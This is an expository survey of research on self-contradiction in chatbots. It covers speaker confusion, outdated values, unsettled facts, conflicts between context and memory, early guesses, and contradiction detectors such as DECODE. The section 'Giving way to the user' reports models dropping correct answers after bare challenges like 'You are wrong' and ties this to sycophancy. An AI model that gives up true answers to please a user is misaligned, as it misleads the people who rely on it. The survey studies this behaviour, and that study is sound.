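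Newer models seem better at keeping track of who did what. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other models struggled, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey found a likely reason for the difficulty by studying Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. At each point in a text, the model represents the person it is reading about and the previous person separately. It uses its representation of the previous person to work out who came after whom or whether neighbouring descriptions conflict, but not to answer a direct question such as who is tall, although the answer can be decoded from it.

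Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar arrangement in conversations between a user and an assistant. One of the model's representations held what the current speaker had said earlier, so it referred to the user during the user's turns and to the assistant during the assistant's. The model had no fixed place for "what the user said". The researchers did not test whether this causes the model to mix up speakers, but it is a possible cause to investigate.

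### Confusing the speakers

Older chatbots often mixed up what they had said with what their partner had said. Sato, Akama and colleagues documented this in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. They searched written conversations between people for follow-up questions, meaning questions about something the other person had already mentioned. To do this automatically, they used a chatbot model to estimate how probable each question was with and without the earlier statement. A question that became much less probable without the statement was likely to be a follow-up to it.

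Sato and colleagues collected 4,350 conversations that ended in a question and had eight chatbots each write the next reply. In one, a speaker had hurt a toe doing ballet and the partner asked whether the speaker practised often. A chatbot, writing as the injured speaker, replied that it didn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance. Three workers judged each reply. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them found a contradiction, and as consistent only if all three found none. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. On average, about 30% of the eight replies to a question were contradictory.

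That figure is much higher than the chatbots' ordinary rate because, for each reply, the researchers generated 100 candidates and kept the one that an existing detector rated most likely to be a contradiction. In a smaller trial, where seven of the chatbots gave their most probable reply, at least four of ten workers saw a contradiction in 3.3% of the replies to follow-up questions about the previous turn, compared with 1.6% for questions picked at random. Even in the main collection, ChatGPT, the newest of the eight, contradicted itself far less often than the rest, with 113 contradictory replies and 3,685 consistent ones. The collection is therefore better evidence of what triggered contradictions in chatbots of that period than of how often they occurred. It later proved useful for training detectors.

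Three features of the partner's last message made contradictions slightly more common:

| Feature of the partner's message | Contradictory replies with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question worded as a statement | 35% | 30% |
| A factual statement | 31% | 30% |
| The word "how" | 33% | 30% |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, but they are small. A classifier that was about 80% accurate had labelled the first two features, and its errors may have obscured the differences. Sato and colleagues suggest that a question worded as a statement asks the speaker to confirm something, and that the chatbots did not recognise this. When the partner made factual statements, the chatbots may have taken them for their own. In one conversation, a speaker had taken photographs in the snow over the weekend. The partner wrote that they had only had rain, and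 asked whether the speaker's weekend had been relaxing. The chatbot Plato-2, writing as the first speaker, replied that it had enjoyed the cold rain.

The chatbots also contradicted themselves within a single reply. One wrote that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. Among 50 contradictory replies from each chatbot, seven of the eight chatbots had at least four like this, and Blenderbot 3 had 12. There were none among ChatGPT's replies or among 200 contradictory replies that people had written for the DECODE benchmark. People who invent a contradiction evidently make it conflict with an earlier turn and keep the reply itself coherent. The chatbots' contradictions were also vaguer. When one worker flagged a reply, the other two agreed 78% of the time if a person had written it and 30% of the time if a chatbot had.

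Today's assistants usually receive a transcript that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. These labels should help, but they don't distinguish between people who share an assistant, as happens in households, care settings and cars, so the assistant can attribute one person's history to another. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such situations, also describes voice assistants that mistook a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user and let that person change the user's request.

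### Old values that survive an update

When people change their minds, both their old and new statements stay in the transcript, and a model may rely on the old one. In an example from *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, a user's favourite dip changed from hummus to spinach artichoke dip, but a model asked for the current favourite answered hummus.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, built DynDST to test whether models keep track of a user's changes of mind. They took 8,001 conversations in which customers book travel or look for places to visit, and added a change of mind to each. In one, the customer asks for a college to visit, then writes "In fact" and asks for a park. A few messages later, the customer asks which type of attraction they were interested in, and the correct answer is "park" alone. In a second version, the customer says outright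 that the first request was a mistake, and the assistant replies that it has updated its memory.

Chen and Huang tested models from 2023 and early 2024. These are the shares of conversations in which the models gave the new value, taking the majority answer of five runs:

| Model | "In fact" and the new request | Old request withdrawn explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 76% |
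| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 49% |

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Chen and Huang guess that GPT-4's training against malicious prompts made it more resistant to changes, but they didn't test this. Short corrections caused the most trouble. When the customer wrote only something like "In fact, park", GPT-3.5 gave the new value 51% of the time, compared with 77% when the short correction also withdrew the old request. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the customer's wording, because the explicit version also included the assistant's confirmation.

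Recent models handle simple updates much better. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reassigned one variable and then asked models for its latest value. With 256 old values in the input, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Length alone did not cause the errors. In a related test with 320-line prompts, GPT-4o and the other large models answered every prompt correctly when nothing had been updated, but made mistakes when the prompts contained 64 old values.

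Strong models still make many errors when a history contains a long series of dependent changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked where things were at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's answers were cut off by a length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the input stated the final positions. Few conversations contain thousands of dependent changes, so these results show the models' limits rather than how often ordinary users will meet the problem.

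The same researchers also looked inside smaller open-weight models. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, a probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% and 82%, respectively, so the models had selected the wrong value rather than lost the new one. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was also 19 percentage points larger when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of the old-value errors in five of the seven models tested, which is good evidence that attention was part of the cause.

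A simplified model with a single layer shows why repeated changes are a problem. Suppose that the model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, and that the current value has the score s_c and the old values the scores s_1 to s_k. The probability of copying the current value is then:

P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_k))

Suppose Dana changes the number of guests, and the model gives the current number twice the weight of each old one. After one change, the model copies the current number with a probability of 2/3. After four changes, the probability is 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3, even though the current number's weight hasn't changed. Real models have many layers and can do better than this, but each old value is another number they could copy by mistake.

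Mentioning an old value can lead a model to return it, even when the mention says the value no longer applies. In another test, a user said that visual learning was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value in 15% of its answers, and moving the user's remark closer to the question raised this to 37%. GPT-4o never made this mistake in the test.

Sometimes the user never states the change, as with the chief executive in HorizonBench. Li and colleagues gave 25 models five possible replies to each question, one of which often matched the outdated preference. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 53% of the time. The models slightly favoured the outdated option, which made up 29% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if those answers had been spread evenly. They were about three percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than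 on unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore had other causes. The researchers also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which lowered all the scores.

A later, more informative test asked newer models 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. They did no better when the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. So the models had the evidence but failed to infer the change. By the definitions used here, their wrong replies are closer to commonsense contradictions than to lapses of memory, because what the user wrote rules them out only when combined with background knowledge, such as how a new job usually changes a person's habits.

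How clearly an event implies a new preference depends on the case. A majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. But Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, and only 17.5% of the planned events in their lives were followed by a clear shift in several related preferences. An assistant that assumed a change after every piece of news would often be wrong too, so in many cases it would do better to ask.

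### When the model can repeat the detail and still gets it wrong

Some contradictions occur even when the model has read the history correctly. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, such as a budget, and then asked them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more ambitious. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a separate request to restate the constraints. Every restatement that wasn't cut off by a length limit was at least 80% accurate. Yet in many runs the final proposal departed from at least one constraint the model had just restated. The share of such runs ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B.

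Those figures depend heavily on the judge, which was Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.4 judged instead, the range was 42% to 99%. Most of the departures Opus found stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters, who looked for outright violations, found at least one in 37% of the proposals written under pressure and in 8% of those written in a single turn. A model can therefore break a constraint that it can repeat on request, and better memory alone would not prevent this.

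## How a model invents or changes a fact while answering

Some contradictions arise while the model is writing its reply, even though it has the history and has read it correctly. The model may have no settled fact to state, or it may state a familiar fact instead of what the user wrote. An early guess may influence later replies, or the model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing the model or its input, but have only inferred others from how models behave.

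### Facts the model never settled

Suppose Dana asks when the author of an obscure cookbook was born. After "She was born in", the model might give 1955 a probability of 40%, and 1957 and 1960 30% each. Two separate conversations would then produce different years with a probability of:

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66

Within one conversation, the first answer normally stays in the transcript, which makes the model much more likely to give the same year again. But the model may in effect sample a new year if the software has shortened the history, or if Dana raises the fact indirectly, for example by asking how old the author was when the book came out.

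Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, measured how often ChatGPT's facts changed when it wrote a sentence twice. They asked it for encyclopedia-style texts and used a program to pick out simple facts, such as the birth date of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, which ChatGPT gave as August 15, 1955. They then removed the date and asked ChatGPT to rewrite the sentence after the same opening. This time it wrote 1960. The two versions conflicted for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and both were false in 63.1% of the conflicting pairs. For 35.2% of the contradictions, online text neither confirmed nor refuted the claims.

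These figures are for a 2023 model, and they show that ChatGPT had no fixed answer to many of the questions its texts touched on. They don't measure how often readers saw a contradiction, because the second sentence was an alternative that ChatGPT would not normally have written. Some conflicts may have arisen because the researchers worded the second request differently from the first, rather than by chance.

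The wording of a question can change a model's answer when the model has learned two versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that, for facts that had changed over time, four open-weight models often gave the outdated version even though they had also stored the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. Replacing the model's internal state at a single upper layer flipped the answer in 72% to 85%, which is causal evidence that the model was selecting between two stored answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced such conflicts to the last few layers of four models and suggests, more tentatively, that the prompt determines which version the model gives. If so, differently worded questions about the same fact could get conflicting answers in one conversation, even at a temperature of zero.

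Guessing games show the problem clearly. In a game printed in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word and that the word had no "A". When the player asked it to be honest, it replied that it had never stored a word. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits how chat software works. A reasoning model could choose a word in its intermediate steps, but that helps only if the software keeps those steps for later turns.

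In Twenty Questions, the model can likewise rely only on its earlier answers. In an example from *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), it confirms that the object is heavier than an elephant and later confirms that it is lighter than a cat. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In November 2026, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* argued that chat and voice assistants still could not host Bulls and Cows, a game in which players guess a hidden number.

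### When training outweighs the conversation

Suppose Dana writes that her family makes pesto with walnuts and later asks the assistant to write out the recipe. Writing "pine nuts" would be a partner contradiction. Most pesto recipes use pine nuts, so without her remark the model might favour "pine nuts" over "walnuts" by 19 to 1. If her remark multiplies the odds of "walnuts" by 38, they become 2 to 1 in favour, and the model writes "walnuts" with a probability of 67%. If the model had learned the usual recipe more firmly, with starting odds of 99 to 1, the same remark would raise the probability of "walnuts" to only 28%.

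Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this competition in 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across 47,299 prompts about capitals, the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because some smaller ones had never learned the facts. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that appear often in text.

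The balance was unstable, however. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, much as other subjects come between related turns in a conversation, had opposite effects in different models. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%, while in one of the Ministral models it lowered that share by 39 points. Only a coherent passage elaborating on the false claim had a consistent effect, raising the share in every model. It is therefore risky to conclude from one prompt that a model generally follows the conversation or its training.

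Stronger models usually follow an explicit statement when it comes just before the question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film, and put a document containing a false answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The rate fell to 8% for Claude and 6% for GPT-5.5, but only to 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. A current assistant would therefore probably follow what Dana said about walnuts if she had just said it, but the experiment did not test what happens forty turns later.

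Experiments that change the competition inside the model give this mechanism causal support. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shifted the balance between a recalled fact and a false one in the prompt by modifying attention. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found that some attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, mostly supplied memorised facts while others mostly supplied facts from the prompt. Disabling one kind or the other steered the answer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the original findings on the older models GPT-2 and Pythia, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that memory and context overlap and don't belong to separate heads. The competition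 is well established in small models, but no simple mechanism seems to control it.

### Early guesses that bind later replies

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* includes a problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour overall, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours". When it answers again, after writing "It will take", it might give "five" a probability of 60% and "three" 30%, when "three" would have had perhaps 5% without the earlier reply. If it writes "three" again, it contradicts what the user has just said about melting.

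The study split 600 instructions like this one into smaller pieces, covering programming, database queries, arithmetic and three other tasks. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Each conversation was run ten times, for more than 200,000 in all. When the pieces came one at a time, GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on programming and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Even these lower scores were somewhat generous, because a model could attempt an answer at any turn, and a correct one ended the conversation. The rewording was not the main cause of the drop, since models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message scored 95% as well as on the original instructions.

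To separate lost ability from lost reliability, the researchers compared the ten runs of each instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting up the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but good and bad runs of the same task then differed by about 50 points.

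Removing randomness by setting the temperature to zero helped little when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once. Two turns were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, and the researchers found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The experiment shows that splitting up an instruction causes worse answers. The researchers inferred from patterns in the conversations that models rely too much on their own guesses, but they did not test this explanation by removing those guesses.

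Liu and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They argue that early guessing is a reasonable result of training models to be helpful, and that the models fail because they misread what a vague user wants. The simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, so a model may take the next piece of information as approval of its earlier answer. Liu and colleagues retested four of the tasks with the pieces of information in a more natural order, and GPT-5.2's score still fell from about 91% to 48.5%. It recovered to 72.6% when a second model first rewrote the user's messages as one complete request. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that stored facts about the user raised it only to 56.5%.

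These results are good evidence against simple forgetting, but they don't rule out the effect of early guesses. One rule for the rewriting was to collect details from the user's messages while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". The rewriting therefore both clarified the user's wishes and removed the assistant's guesses, and either change could explain the gain. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether training for helpfulness causes the guessing. Models do sometimes ask for clarification before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where assistants could search documents, 44% of replies attempted an answer and 41% asked for it.

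Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the guesses more directly. They took finished conversations on the same six tasks, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Before this editing, splitting a task across several messages instead of giving it in one lowered scores by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, and between 19 and 22 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Editing raised the average score by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average drop. In a smaller comparison, filler of about the same length as the original replies helped just as much as the single word, so the benefit did not come just from a shorter history.

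The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions. They fell by 13 points on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code.

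Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is inflated, because most conversations offered several replies to replace and a rerun can succeed by luck. Even at a temperature of zero, only 72% of a selected set of edits had the same kind of effect in three runs. Li and colleagues therefore reran 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations without editing them. Conversations with a single reply replaced still scored 8.5 points higher on average than these plain reruns, and those with all replies replaced scored 36 points higher. This is solid evidence that the model's own replies caused some of its failures, though it comes from one fairly small model and conversations chosen because they had failed.

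Similar errors occur in ordinary use. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the replies in 150 real conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged that 104 of 729 replies, or 14%, had carried over something harmful from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP to group data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The new code kept a setting that suited only UMAP. Other replies repeated an invented fact or continued an earlier version of the task after the user had changed it.

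Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length in 96 of the flagged cases, and none of the new replies showed the problem. This is limited evidence, because random text contains no earlier mistake to carry over and the researchers did not report rerunning these cases with the original history. GPT-5.2 seemed to treat the random text as its own work, though. In one reply it wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised.

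*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first choice was visible and there was no advice. Showing the first choice also raised Gemma's confidence above what the evidence justified.

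On a much easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers put the wrong answer in Gemma's earlier turn. Gemma gave a different answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. A model therefore seems most likely to stick to an earlier guess when it is unsure, as it must be when the user has given only half the details.

Newer models still struggle when the user revises a request instead of completing it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), such revisions lowered models' accuracy by up to about 30% compared with a single message. GPT-5.1 sometimes used all 100 of its allowed tool calls on a programming task without finishing.

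### Giving way to the user

A model that sticks to its own guess may still abandon a correct answer when someone disagrees. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that tomatoes come from the Americas, an answer it gave a probability of 90%. She replies only "You are wrong." Her reply contains no evidence, but it makes a correction a natural continuation. The probability of "the Americas" might fall to 55% and that of "Italy" rise to 35%.

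Kumaran and colleagues compared such shifts with those of an ideal reasoner. Say a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become:

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

In this example, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would leave the model in this example about 27% confident, so it would switch answers. Supporting advice changed Gemma's confidence by about the right amount. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, compared with 39% when it was visible. A model that overreacts to opposing advice but also favors an answer it can see can therefore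 hold on to its answer in one conversation and give it up too easily in another.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed when the user repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns without adding any information. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on maths questions fell from 31.5% to as low as 19.1% after "You are wrong". Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% after "Think again".

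As a control, He and colleagues gave Gemini 500 questions nine times each without any challenge. Its accuracy varied by less than 3 points, so the challenges caused the decline, not the repetition. Some other models also changed their answers when each challenge came with a reworded version of the question. After five rounds of "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths questions fell from 80.4% to 50.0%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%.

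He and colleagues described the flips with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let a be the share of correct answers, p the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong after a challenge, and q the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Then:

next a = (1 − p) × a + q × (1 − a)

long-run a = q / (p + q)

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, with p = 10% and q = 5%, would fall to 73% after one challenge, 44% after nine, and 33% in the long run. Even then, about one in 15 of its answers would switch between right and wrong at each challenge. Challenges can also help a weak model. With the same p and q, a model that started at 10% would improve towards 33%. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano improved from about 10% to about 12%, which He and colleagues suspect came from random switching.

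The chain's accuracy predictions for the tenth turn, after repeated "Think again" challenges, were within 0.4 points of the actual figure for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. It is therefore a useful summary of how often answers flip, but it doesn't explain why a particular answer flips.

Newer models also give way to a bare assertion. In a second part of Jeripity Venkata's experiment, each model first answered the question itself. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", stated a false answer and asked again. These are the shares of questions on which the models adopted the false answer:

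| Model | Little-known subjects | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |

Most of the models were less likely to adopt a false answer if they had already answered the question. GPT-5.5 adopted it 84% of the time overall, compared with 98% when it saw the false statement without having answered. The earlier answer had to appear as the model's own turn, because GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98% of the time when the user only reminded it of what it had said. DeepSeek had low rates, but it didn't usually keep its original answer, since about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Some of the abandoned answers were also wrong. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%.

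Training is a plausible reason for this deference. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and if raters favour replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. He and colleagues connect their results to research on sycophancy, including a benchmark called SycEval, in which models showed signs of changing their answer under pressure from the user in 58% of cases. But changed answers alone don't show that this training caused them, since a model could also have learned from ordinary text that a correction usually follows an objection.

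A better test compares the same model before and after this kind of training. Fouilhé and colleagues did this for a related behaviour, following a false statement in the prompt. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made the Qwen3 models give the memorised answer 13 points less often, while instruction training made the Ministral-3 models give it 21 points more often. Later training can therefore change how often a model keeps to a memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it, but these experiments don't show that rewarding agreement causes the change, and none of their prompts included a user objecting.

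## Detectors that compare one utterance with another

A program can detect a contradiction without identifying its cause. It needs the text of the conversation and a way to judge whether two statements can both be true, and NLI models already make that judgment for pairs of sentences. Researchers therefore split conversations into pairs of utterances and trained NLI models on them. These detectors are small and take little compute to run, but how well they work depends heavily on the source of the contradictions in their training data.

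### Dialogue NLI

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, assumed that every contradiction lies within one pair of sentences, either two utterances by the same speaker or an utterance and a sentence from that speaker's persona. This leaves out conflicts that arise only among three or more sentences. For example, any two of "I have two brothers", "I have no sisters" and "My parents had five children" can be true together, but all three cannot. The researchers also treated two utterances as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to say both. By that standard "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor", although a few people are both.

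Training an NLI model takes many labeled pairs, and Welleck and colleagues generated most of the labels automatically. They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played characters with short written profiles. Annotators reduced each of the 10,832 profile sentences to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (I, have, pet, dog). A program then attached the triples to utterances with matching words. Two sentences with the same triple counted as an entailment. The program made contradictions by pairing sentences whose triples clashed, such as liking and disliking cooking, or by changing a number, so that three sisters became four. This produced 310,110 training pairs.

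Many of the automatic labels were doubtful. Three people labeled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and for a quarter of the pairs fewer than two of them agreed with the automatic label. The best model matched 88% of all the test labels and 92% of those that people had confirmed. A similar model trained on SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, got 47% of the confirmed pairs right, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label. So a detector for conversations needs conversational training data. But the Persona-Chat pairs mostly cover personal facts such as pets, jobs and hobbies, and an assistant that gives conflicting advice about a recipe contradicts itself in a different way.

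### DECODE

Nie and colleagues wanted to cover contradictions of every kind, so they had people write them. Crowd workers received part of a conversation between two people and added one or two messages, the last of which had to contradict something its speaker had said before. They also marked the earlier messages it contradicted. In one dialogue, a speaker hopes the other will stay in touch with some old friends, then in the next message advises forgetting about them.

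The researchers collected 17,713 contradicting dialogues. Three more people checked some of them, and all three saw a contradiction in 4,121, about 65% of those checked. The researchers used only these 4,121 for validation and testing, which makes the test easier than everyday use, where many contradictions are debatable. They took an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same source collections as consistent examples.

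They also built an outside test from conversations between crowd workers and a range of chatbots, including versions of BlenderBot. The workers marked any reply in which the bot contradicted itself, and some had instructions to goad the bots into doing so. The test has 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction.

Nie and colleagues compared two designs, both built mainly on RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further to classify text. The first design reads the whole history together with the last turn. If the turns are u_0 to u_n, and f gives the probability that its second input contradicts its first, then:

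p = f([u_0, u_1, ..., u_(n−1)], u_n)

The second design takes only the set S of earlier turns by the speaker of the last turn. It scores each of them against the last turn and keeps the highest score:

p = max { f(u_i, u_n) : u_i in S }

Either detector reports a contradiction if p is above 0.5. The pairwise detector also shows which earlier turn is contradicted, because it scores each one separately.

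Here is how the pairwise detector might score the assistant's replies to Dana. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Score against turn 2 | Against turn 4 | Against turn 6 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 4 (two eggs) | 0.94 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Turn 6 (ham with melon) | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | 0.03 |
| Turn 8 (ice cream) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The detector catches the eggs because the assistant had written that the recipe contained none. It misses the ham, which conflicts with Dana's statement in turn 1 that she is a vegetarian. Turn 1 is not in S because Dana wrote it, so the model never receives the statement, and training cannot fix this. The detector misses the ice cream for the same reason, and even with turn 1 in S, it would have to infer that ice cream melts.

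Adding Dana's turns to S would cause another problem, because the detector would need to know who "I" refers to each time. "I am a vegetarian" and "I eat everything" contradict each other if one person says both, but not if Dana says the first and a chatbot with a persona says the second. Taking the maximum also means that retracted claims still count. If the assistant openly corrects itself and writes that the recipe does contain eggs, each later mention of the eggs still scores high against turn 2.

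### What the whole-history detector had learned

Nie and colleagues trained both designs on DECODE and ran four tests. Two of them altered the human-written contradictions. In one, the researchers inserted a pair of unrelated turns between the two conflicting ones, which leaves the contradiction in place. In the other, they deleted the contradicted turns along with the partner's turns that went with them, so that the last turn no longer contradicted anything. These are the shares that each detector got right:

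| Test | Whole history | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradictions with unrelated turns inserted | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradictions with the contradicted turns deleted | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history detector did better on dialogues like those it had trained on and much worse on the chatbots' conversations. The deletion test explains why. The detector still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of the dialogues when nothing was left to contradict, so in those cases it can't have relied on a conflict between two turns.

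Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned superficial patterns in the training data. They do not identify the patterns, but one possible source is how they built the data. Crowd workers deliberately wrote every contradictory ending, while the consistent dialogues kept the endings of ordinary conversations. A model could therefore get many labels right from the style of the last message, such as an abrupt reversal or a blunt "I never". Such a model would also do well when unrelated turns were inserted, because every dialogue in that test still ends in a contradiction written by a crowd worker.

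The pairwise design limits this shortcut but does not remove it, since the detector still raised a false alarm in 22% of the dialogues with deleted turns. Ignoring the partner's turns explains only a small part of the pairwise design's 15-point advantage on the chatbots' conversations. When the researchers gave the whole-history design only the last speaker's turns, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Scoring each pair separately seems to account for the rest of the advantage.

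The training data and the underlying model also affected accuracy. A pairwise detector trained on Dialogue NLI scored 75.3% on the chatbots' conversations, nine points lower than one trained on DECODE. On human-written dialogues, pairwise detectors built on Electra and BART were about as accurate as the one built on RoBERTa. They scored only 80.8% and 79.2% on the chatbots' conversations, so a detector's accuracy on one collection is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

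### False alarms when contradictions are rare

Half of the dialogues in these tests end in a contradiction, which is far more than in real use. Nie and colleagues therefore also measured how often the pairwise detector flagged different kinds of turns as contradictory. It flagged 74.3% of the chatbot turns that all three annotators had called contradictory, and between 44% and 46% of those that only one or two had. It flagged 5.5% of the turns written by people, and 22.9% of the turns in a category that the paper labels "Bot".

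What these rates mean for a user depends on the prevalence, the share of turns that really are contradictions:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

If 5% of replies contain a contradiction, roughly the rate for chatbots in 2021, then 50 of every 1,000 replies are contradictions, and the detector finds 37 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, it also flags 52 of the 950 consistent replies, so 37 of its 89 flags are correct, a precision of about 42%. With a false-alarm rate of 22.9%, it flags 218 consistent replies, and its precision is 37/255, or about 15%.

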